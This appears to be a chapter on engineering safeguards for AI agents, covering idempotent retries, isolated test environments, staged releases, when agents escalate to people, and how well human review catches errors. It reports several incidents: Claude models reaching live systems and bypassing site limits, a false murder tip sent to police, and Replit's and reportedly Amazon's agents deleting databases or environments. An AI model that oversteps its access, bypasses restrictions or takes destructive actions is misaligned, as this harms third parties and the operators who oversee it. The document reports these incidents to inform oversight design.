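Retrying a payment after a timeout is safe only if the operation is idempotent, meaning that running it five times has the same effect as running it once. Setting a price to $20 is idempotent, but raising it by $2 isn't. Payment systems often make payments idempotent by having the agent send a unique key with each one. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the first result without moving any more money.

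A program that resends a call sends the same idempotency key, but an agent that restarts the whole task may create a new payment with a new key, and the bank will then pay twice. The key should therefore come from the task, for instance from the invoice number, so that it stays the same for every attempt. This prevents a second payment, but it doesn't help if the first one went to the wrong account.

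An isolated environment, such as the separate copies of the development system that Stripe gives its agents, keeps failed attempts away from live systems only if the isolation is real. Krentsel and colleagues describe a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had got into the live systems of three organisations, in one run each, through a misconfigured test environment. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Krentsel and colleagues recommend verifying the isolation before a test, blocking every connection the task doesn't need and keeping live passwords out of reach.

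Limiting an agent's access prevents harmful actions more reliably than instructions do. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a customer's database despite its instructions. With read-only access, it couldn't have done so.

A trial run, or "dry run", reports what an action would do without doing it. Suppose an agent has to delete about 400 inactive accounts, and the trial run lists 40,000 because the agent's search also matched everyone who had never changed their password. A rule that blocks deletions of more than 500 accounts would stop the agent before it deleted any. Once a list is approved, the real run should delete only the accounts on it, because a repeated search might match different ones.

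### Taking an action back

A compensating action makes up for an earlier one that the agent can't erase. Suppose an agent books a flight, reserves a hotel room and emails the itinerary to the traveller. If the hotel turns out to be full, the agent can cancel the flight, perhaps for a $50 fee. A second email can correct the first, but only if the traveller reads it before leaving for the airport. The agent should therefore send the itinerary last, after every step that might fail. The cancellation can time out, so it too should be safe to repeat.

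Restoring a previous version is easier for code than for data, which keeps changing. If a shop backs up its database at midnight and an agent deletes the orders at 3 p.m., the backup is missing 15 hours of orders. Many databases keep a log of every change, which can fill that gap if the agent hasn't deleted the log too.

A release that changes the format of stored data can also be hard to reverse, because the old program may not be able to read the new format. Engineers often add the new fields first and remove the old ones only after the new version has run well for a while. Similarly, a system can hide a deleted record at once but wait a month to erase it, so the deletion can be undone during that month.

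### Three hours at 1%

In a staged release, a few users get the new version before everyone else. Krentsel and colleagues describe four stages. Engineers first run the new version on recorded or simulated requests. They then run it as a shadow deployment, where it receives copies of live requests but its answers don't reach users. A small "canary" group of users then gets the new version, and the release gradually expands to everyone. The shadow version must also be isolated, or it may charge real cards while processing the copied requests.

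Suppose a shop takes 100,000 orders an hour, of which 1% normally fail, and a faulty new version raises this to 2%. If everyone gets the new version at once, 1,000 extra orders fail each hour. If monitoring detects the fault after an hour and restoring the old version takes six minutes, 1,100 extra orders fail in total.

If only 1% of orders go through the new version, it handles 1,000 an hour. About 10 of these would fail anyway, and the fault raises that number to about 20. Suppose an alarm goes off when 18 or more orders fail in an hour. If failures occur at random, the alarm has about a 70% chance of detecting the fault in any one hour and a 1.4% chance of going off for a sound version. Over three hours, it detects the fault 97% of the time and stops about 4% of sound releases.

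| Release plan | Average number of extra failed orders |
|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1,100 |
| 1% for three hours, then everyone | 44 |
| 1% for three hours, 10% for one hour, then everyone | 18 |

In the second plan, only about 15 of the 44 failures happen during the 1% stage. The rest come from the small chance that monitoring misses the fault and everyone gets the new version. A stage at 10% removes most of that risk, because 100 extra failures an hour are hard to miss.

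Whether 15 failures are acceptable depends on the harm each one does. The shop can apologise for 15 failed orders, but if each failure sends a customer's address to a stranger, staging only reduces the number of disclosures. Some actions also cannot be staged. An agent can email 1% of customers first, but deleting a shared database affects everyone at once.

A silent fault, such as the wrong tax on every order, doesn't raise the failure count, so the faulty version passes every stage.

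### A false tip found after 72 days

Waiting a few hours between stages doesn't help if a mistake takes months to notice. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police, who hadn't known about the tip, called the delay "unacceptable".

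The police site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. If it had, they could have spent more than two months on a false lead before Anthropic warned them.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Listing every harmful action in advance is hard. Running the tasks on copies of the web pages would have kept the false tip from reaching anyone, even with the same instructions.

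The tip was one of several incidents reported in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server or reached data that required an access token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

In most of the cases described in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Claude couldn't complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a particular risk in a retry loop, where an agent may treat a refusal as one more failure to overcome. Anthropic is changing its training to make such workarounds less likely and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to the article.

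### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

People disagree about what caused an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. It reportedly lasted 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem on its own. An anonymous source quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

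Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it.

Both accounts of the cause could be true, since an agent can delete an environment only if it has permission to. According to TechTarget, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

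The number of outages is also disputed. The Financial Times had four sources for two outages involving Kiro, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to Gizmodo, the newspaper reported that the other incident didn't affect any AWS service that customers use.

In March 2026, more than 22,000 users reported problems with Amazon's shopping website and app, which Amazon put down to "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026). The Financial Times then reported that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked partly to AI-assisted changes. It also reported a new rule requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers, as summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter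 for AI-generated code*.

Amazon's spokesperson gave a different account in IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, saying that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code and that AWS was not involved. If so, reviewing AI-written code would not have prevented any of them. After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, a remedy that more closely matched the cause it gave.

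### How many agent changes does nobody review?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measurement of unreviewed changes, using the histories of 2,860 public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for changes written by people.

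These rates pool all the changes, so large projects count most. Weighting every project equally over the whole period gives averages of 34.5% for agents' changes and 30.5% for people's.

The person who had set the agent to work did much of the review. In the average project, that person was the only human to take part in reviewing 40.1% of agents' changes, while 21.5% of people's changes were reviewed only by the person who wrote them. If unreviewed changes are included, nobody else looked at about 75% of agents' changes and 52% of people's. It is debatable whether someone checking their own agent's work counts as an independent reviewer. They didn't write the code, but they did write the request, and if they left out a requirement there, they may also overlook it in review.

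In a smaller, more recent sample, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that 44.3% of 230 agent changes merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer. The definitions differ here too, since *Coding Agents* doesn't count reviews by a change's author, so its figure doesn't show a rise from 12%.

Automatic reviews can make human oversight look more common than it is. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' changes had a recorded review, but other agents were the only reviewers for 58% of those changes. About 30% of all changes therefore had a recorded review by a person. The true share may be higher, because a maintainer may read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

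Unreviewed changes aren't always careless. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that in five projects, about 19% of merged agent changes had no third-party approval. For people's changes it was about 36%, mostly because developers often merged their own work. Almost all the agent changes in these projects came from one agent, Devin.

Projects also seem to choose what to review according to risk. Among projects that merged some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged that way, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. A change to a test can't break the product directly, but if an agent weakens a test, the checker may accept more wrong patches from then on.

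### What happens after the merge

Reverts are one measure of later failure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that 11.5% of people's merged changes were followed by a revert within 90 days, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may do better or worse. The rates are approximate because the method searched later changes to the same file for messages about reverts, and some of those changes may have reverted something else.

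Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by people. They found no significant difference in reverts. Agents' changes produced 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line as people's. Some of these warnings may be false alarms, but security faults matter more than most because a patch cannot recover data that has already leaked.

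The bug-fix result depends partly on how researchers decide which later edits are bug fixes. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the analysis on changes from 215 projects and got different results with different classification methods. Simple keyword rules matched human labels poorly, while language models matched human labels about as well as two people match each other. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and the resulting labels closely matched one author's on a sample of 100 edits.

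Evidence that links missing review to later problems is weaker. Xia and Miller compared how quickly later edits changed or removed lines of code written by agents and by people in each project. For every 10-point rise in the share of changes merged without review, the rate for agents' lines rose by about 6% relative to people's, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 12%. The measure also includes edits that add features, so it isn't a failure rate, and projects that skip review may differ in other ways, such as having fewer experienced maintainers.

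## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

The rule for one more attempt applies to work that the checker has rejected. An agent may also be unsure whether to act on a result that passed every check. It can then act and risk a mistake, or ask a person and take up some of their time.

### A 95% threshold

Let p be the chance that the result is right, R the cost of a review and E the cost of acting on a wrong result. If the reviewer always puts a wrong result right, asking costs R, while acting costs (1 − p)E on average. Acting is cheaper if

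p > 1 − R/E.

If a review costs $50 and a mistake costs $1,000, an agent should ask a person when it is less than 95% likely to be right. An agent that is 97% likely to be right should act, because its mistakes would cost an average of $30 per task, which is less than the review. At 90% they would cost $100, so the agent should ask. If a mistake cost only $100, the threshold would be 50%.

The rule comes from early work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The machine only has to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*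 (2020) points out, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision if the threshold is 80%.

But the rule depends on a probability that the operator can trust. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people rarely have in real problems. In the $50 example, an agent that overrates its chances by ten points will act when it is only 85% likely to be right. It then loses $150 on average to save a $50 review, so its overconfidence wastes up to $100 per task. An agent that underrates its chances by ten points never reaches 95%, so it always asks, which wastes up to $50 per task.

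The rule also assumes that the costs are known. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) removes this requirement by limiting the share of cases that the system may reject. Similarly, an operator who can't estimate the cost of mistakes may still know that the team has time for 20 reviews per 100 tasks, and can send it the 20 least certain results.

The last assumption is that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches only a share v of wrong results and leaves right ones alone. Acting is then cheaper if

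p > 1 − R/(vE),

which is the earlier rule for merging before review, applied to one result at a time. If v is 50%, the threshold falls from 95% to 90%. A weak reviewer is a reason to ask less often, because each review prevents less harm. If v is below 5%, a $50 review isn't worth buying even for a result that is certain to be wrong.

### Eight models with the same odds

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how language models make this choice. Eight models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Most cases came with a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

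For each model, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which it would ask half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100%, so they would ask more than half the time even about near-certain cases. Larger models did not consistently ask more readily, since the larger Qwen model asked more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini asked less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

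The paper compares these figures with 75%, the right threshold if making a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question. But at this stage the models had not been told how bad either was, so their thresholds were arbitrary rather than wrong. A company that switches models without stating how it weighs mistakes against questions may get far more or far fewer questions than before.

The researchers then told two of the models that a mistake carried four times the penalty of asking, and let them reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

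| What the model got | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. It then made the right choice in nearly every test, including those on the films, which weren't in its training data.

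When the hint was missing, the trained model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to estimate the chance that its own answer was right, and real tasks seldom provide that figure.

### Which tasks will the agent get wrong?

Without hints, GPT-5-mini asked about as often as a model that expected to be right 80% of the time, which is close to its true accuracy of 78%. The two figures are close because its errors cancelled out in the average. It underrated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan applications and overrated it by as much as 27 points on some Wikipedia comments.

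Even an agent with no such errors may fail to identify which tasks to pass on. Suppose two agents each get 70 of 100 tasks right. One reports 70% confidence on every task. The other reports 98% on 50 tasks, of which it gets 49 right, and 42% on the other 50, of which it gets 21 right. Both are perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 95%, the first agent asks about every task, which costs $5,000. The second asks about 50 tasks and makes one mistake on the rest, for a total cost of $3,500. The second agent has better discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues found to improve less reliably than calibration.

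Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much review this difference can save. Their agents audited patient records, answering questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence rating. Under the policy they tested, results with a high enough rating go through and a clinician decides the rest. If a share q of results goes through, a share a of those is right, and the clinician gets a share h of the others right, the reliability of the whole system is

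qa + (1 − q)h.

The researchers ran 16 agents on 750 cases and used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each agent. They chose the threshold that needed the fewest reviews while keeping reliability at least five points above a target of 76%. They then tested it unchanged on the other 375 cases. To reduce the chance of an agent qualifying by luck, they required the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability to be at least 76%.

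GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence ratings better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Across the 16 agents, this ability was almost uncorrelated with accuracy.

GLM-5.2 shows why the second half of the cases mattered. It needed a clinician for only 10.9% of cases and reached 76.2%, just above the target, but it didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%. Across the range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin, but only 46% would have without it.

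The two percentages make the size of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 look more certain than it is. An agent that uses few different ratings leaves few thresholds to choose from, so even the best one may send too many cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five ratings and could meet the target only if a clinician reviewed every case. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best discrimination of all, but its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points, so it needed almost twice as many reviews as the equally accurate MiniMax-M3.

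No clinician reviewed these cases, either. The researchers assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time, though the cases that reach them are probably harder than average. Sonnet's threshold would still qualify if clinicians were right only 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4's if they were right 81% of the time. The assumption also limits what the system can achieve. At a target of 85%, every agent needed review on more than 90% of cases, but the margin had raised the requirement to 90%, the same as the clinicians' assumed accuracy.

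### Signs other than confidence

A loop can look for likely mistakes without asking the agent how sure it is, for example by running the task twice and comparing the results. Suppose an agent always gets 60 of 100 tasks right and always makes the same mistake on another 20. On the remaining 20, it is right half the time and makes a different mistake each time it fails. A single run leaves 30 wrong results. If the agent runs every task twice and asks a person whenever the results differ, it asks about 15 tasks and leaves 20 wrong results. Those 20 go undetected because both runs make the same mistake.

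This method doubles the amount of computation. For software, the loop should compare the programs' behavior rather than their code, for instance by running both on the same inputs.

Repeated failure of the same check is another sign that the agent should ask a person, and a simple program can detect it. If one test still fails after three different edits, the bug may be too hard for the agent to fix, the test may be wrong, or the test server may lack a file. A person can often tell quickly which it is.

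Missing information is harder to detect. If a customer asks for a replacement jacket without giving a size, the agent may guess the same size on every run, so comparing runs wouldn't reveal that the size is missing. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a question worth asking: the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up with its tools, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. Asking for the jacket size meets all four. Asking for the price fails the second, because the agent can find it on the product page.

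### What should make the agent stop?

An operator can set some hand-off triggers in advance and have a program enforce them regardless of the agent's judgement. Other triggers depend on the agent recognising when they apply.

| Trigger | What the operator can fix in advance | What depends on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The retry budget is used up | The limit and the count | Whether to stop sooner |
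| The work isn't progressing | The measure and the number of tries | Whether the measure still reflects the real goal |
| Confidence is low | The threshold | The confidence itself |
| The next action can't be undone | A list of actions that need approval | Recognising such an action when it isn't on the list |
| The decision belongs to someone else | Spending limits, permissions and owners | Noticing a decision that no rule covers |

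A budget is the most dependable of these triggers but the least informative, because it stops the agent only after the money is spent. A low-confidence trigger can stop the agent before it does any harm, but it won't fire if the agent is overconfident. Most systems therefore need both kinds of trigger, with fixed ones wherever a mistake would be serious, because an agent may work around a restriction instead of stopping, as Claude sometimes did.

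An approval step also has to come before the action. Jarmak observes that if deployment can't be undone, a check afterward can only record what happened. A plan that grows beyond the original request needs an even earlier check, before the agent does the unwanted work.

An agent has to ask a person when it lacks the authority to decide, however confident it is. It may be 99% sure that a customer deserves a $900 refund and still have no right to grant it. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) describe a similar case in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI. An agent proposes a credit above its limit, so a person reviews it. The reviewer changes the amount, which takes it past a second limit, and because the limits apply to people as well as the agent, another reviewer has to join in.

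The draft standard also records "I should not decide this" separately from a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer. This is useful because the remedies differ. A timeout may call for a retry, and low confidence may call for more evidence, but a refund above the limit needs approval from someone with the authority to give it, even if the agent does more work.

### The cost of asking too often

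An agent that asks about everything saves people little work, and people who get too many questions stop reading them properly. This gets worse when real problems are rare, because most alarms can then be false. Jarmak points out that a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is a real problem and the monitor catches 80% of these problems, a million actions yield about 800 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong in more than nine cases out of ten.

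Zhang and colleagues tested a limit on the number of questions, which they call an interruption budget. Eight models handled retail, airline, telecom and shopping requests from simulated customers who revealed details only when asked. Each question used one unit of the customer's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A model judge scored both.

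| Questions allowed | Attention saved | Points lost from a task score of 49.4 | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

With limits on questions, the agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but these percentages make the limits look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing would still have scored about 35. Asking added only about 14 points, and a limit of one question removed half of that gain. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much people value their attention. Questions beyond the third earned about two points per unit of attention, so a customer who values that unit at more than two points is better off with a limit of three.

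Telling the agents to ask sparingly saved only 16% of attention. A better way to save more was to have the model check each question against a record of what the user had already said. Under the same limits, this saved a further 13% with little loss of score, mostly by removing poor questions. Without the record, the same check removed good and poor questions alike.

Two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the cases where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring. The value of the questions accounted for nearly all of this result and their length for very little, so people seem to mind pointless questions more than long ones.

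Models also differed greatly in how useful their questions were. In the telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The models that asked the most useful questions did best with a limit of two or three, and most of the others did best with a limit of one. Setting the same limit for every model would therefore hold back the models whose questions help most.

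Some agents ask too few questions even when there is no limit. In the shopping tasks, they uncovered only 31% of the requirements that customers held back. On research tasks, where users held up to 20 clues and gave one per question, limiting questions saved only 16% of users' attention and lowered scores by 3.1 points. The customers were simulated, and questions helped less when they volunteered more from the start. Nobody knows which kind of simulated customer is closer to real people.

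The limit on questions didn't apply to identity checks or confirmations that the company's rules required. Real systems should keep that exemption, because once an agent in the study had used up its questions, it carried on without asking. That is acceptable for a colour preference but not for permission to delete an account.

### How often Claude Code stops

Records of real use show what happens when people can also interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, up to early 2026. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

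These two trends are consistent, because someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however closely they watched.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, 12% to get missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Of the times people interrupted, 32% were to supply technical context or a correction. In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked for that information first.

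Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. We can't tell from the data whether this is true, because they include the number of stops but not what would have happened if Claude had continued. Claude also classified the data, including the reasons for each stop.

Anthropic separately sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models, and classed 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 tool calls per task would need approval for an irreversible action less than once per task on average. That seems manageable for most agents, but not for one that only answers customers' emails. Such an agent needs a narrower rule, perhaps one that requires approval only for emails that promise money or disclose personal details.

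### What the person needs to know

A message that says only "task failed" leaves the person to repeat the agent's investigation. A useful hand-off gives the goal, what the agent tried, the current state of the work, the reason for stopping and the decision it needs. In the earlier login example, where some staff sign in with a hardware key and have no password, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
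|---|---|
| Goal | Stop people from logging in with an empty password |
| Tried so far | The first patch still let in a missing password. The second passes both tests |
| Current state | The second patch is saved but not merged, and the live site is unchanged |
| Reason for stopping | The patch would lock out 41 staff who use hardware keys, and the bug report doesn't mention them |
| Decision needed | Exempt those 41 accounts, or give them passwords first? The agent recommends the exemption |

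The person can answer this in a few seconds, and the reason for stopping is specific enough to check. Jarmak recommends much the same format: the outcome at stake, a question that someone can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide alone. Jarmak uses it for a personal fleet of agents, which send questions about scope, trust and suspected wrong decisions but don't report routine successes. Jarmak hasn't measured whether this saves attention or lets more faults through.

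The message also has to reach someone who can act on it. Jarmak argues that each question needs a named owner with the power to reject the work, ask for more evidence or narrow the task. A question posted to a shared channel may wait for days because everyone assumes someone else will answer.

While the agent waits for an answer, it must not continue any work that depends on it, because a refusal may come too late. Other agents should continue unrelated work, since stopping them all over one doubtful patch would be wasteful. The hand-off should state which work has paused and what will restart it. An approval should cover only the version the person saw. If the agent revises the login patch after it is approved, the loop should discard the approval and ask again.

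## How well does human review catch what the agent got wrong?

A human reviewer is another checker, whose catch rate is the share of wrong results they stop. In the earlier example with five attempts per task, the tests accepted a right result on 71.3% of tasks and a wrong one on 17.5%. If a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong results, 7% of tasks (17.5% × 0.4) still end with an error in the product. Per 100 tasks, the reviewer reads about 89 changes, of which about four in five are correct, and stops 10 or 11 errors.

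The 60% is an assumption. Every policy that sends work to a person depends on this number, but there is very little evidence of what it is for AI-written code.

### What the experiments measured

Older experiments on human-written code give little reason for confidence in human review. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*). None of them found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably more accurate.

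In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs, looking for problems the researchers had planted. The developers started with no review, a review by ChatGPT, or a supposedly automatic review that correctly listed every planted problem.

The developers kept 89% of the points ChatGPT (GPT-4) raised and mostly looked at the lines it had mentioned. They reported more minor problems than people working alone, but not a larger number of serious ones. Even the complete list saved no time, because they still had to check each point against the code. Most of the planted problems concerned style or structure rather than wrong behaviour.

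Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled parts for up to 60% longer, though their eye movements showed no closer reading. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them, so the study doesn't provide a catch rate.

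In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students who received buggy AI-written programs. The students saw the failing tests, so they already knew something was wrong. Their success therefore measures their ability to fix bugs, but a reviewer has to notice the bug first.

Reviewers had caught 50% of the bugs in CRBugBench, a test from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), but that isn't a true catch rate. The test has 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The researchers fixed the rate at 50% by taking half of the bugs from review comments and half from fixes made after the merge. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

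A team can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting faults. If it plants 20 faults in changes over a month and reviewers catch 12, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. The planted faults have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, and someone has to remove them before the merge. Relying on natural faults takes longer. In an example from Jarmak, 1,000 items include 20 defects, so a random sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one of them changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

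Having two people review the same changes separately gives another estimate. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the second person caught half of the faults the first person found. That suggests a catch rate of about 50% for the second person and a total of about 20 faults, four of which both missed. The method assumes the two reviewers' misses are independent. If both tend to find the easy faults, the true total is higher than estimated and both catch rates are lower.

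### Watching a machine that is usually right

Psychologists studied this kind of supervision in factories, cockpits and control rooms long before coding agents existed. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which is often the hardest part. The operator must watch a process that rarely fails, then take over when it does, with skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge also cites evidence that people's attention slips after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens.

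Only part of this applies to code review. A plant operator may have minutes to act, but a patch can wait while the reviewer reads it, runs it or asks a colleague. The loss of skill and context seems more relevant. A reviewer who has only approved an agent's patches to the login code may not know, as someone who wrote it would, that some staff sign in with hardware keys. It is still unclear whether reviewers lose the ability to find faults after a year or two of not writing code.

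*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on over-reliance. People missed problems that an automated aid had failed to report, and they followed its advice when it was wrong. Both experts and beginners made these errors, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented them. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention.

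The developers in Tufano's experiment concentrated on the places that the automatic review had flagged. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would ignore issues the tool hadn't raised, assuming that "the bot would have written it". But reviewers in that study closed 26.2% of the tool's comments without acting on them, so they didn't accept its advice blindly.

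People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, as an airport screener looks for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

If those rates applied to code, and an agent's share of wrong changes fell from 10% to 1%, the share of all changes that were wrong and still passed review would fall from 1.6% to 0.3%. Users would see about a fivefold improvement, while a team that assumed its old catch rate still held would expect a tenfold one.

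The visual experiments may overstate the effect for code review. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that it largely disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, although later work by Wolfe's group still found it in some harder searches. A code reviewer has time to reconsider, at least while the queue is short.

### The review queue

Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of 10 changes a day. If changes arrive at random and review times vary randomly too, the standard formula for the average time from arrival to finished review is

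1 / (capacity − arrivals).

| Changes arriving per day | Average delay | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

At 10 or more reviews a day, the queue keeps growing. Rejections make it reach that point sooner, because a rejected change needs another review after the agent revises it. If the reviewer sends back 20% of changes each time, eight new changes a day become 8/0.8 = 10 reviews a day, which is enough to make the queue keep growing.

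Many teams now seem to be in this position. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that many changes were skimmed instead of read carefully. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) cite records from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. If that time includes waiting, the queue alone could explain much of the rise, since the delay in the table doubles when arrivals increase from eight a day to nine.

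A reviewer under pressure can shorten the queue by reading less carefully. In the case with 9.5 arrivals a day, speeding up from 10 reviews a day to 12 cuts the average delay from two days to less than half a day. If the catch rate falls from 60% to 45% as a result, the share of tasks that deliver an error rises from 7% to 9.6%. A manager who tracks only waiting time would see a large improvement and miss the added errors. The 45% is an assumption, since none of these studies measured how the catch rate changes as a queue grows.

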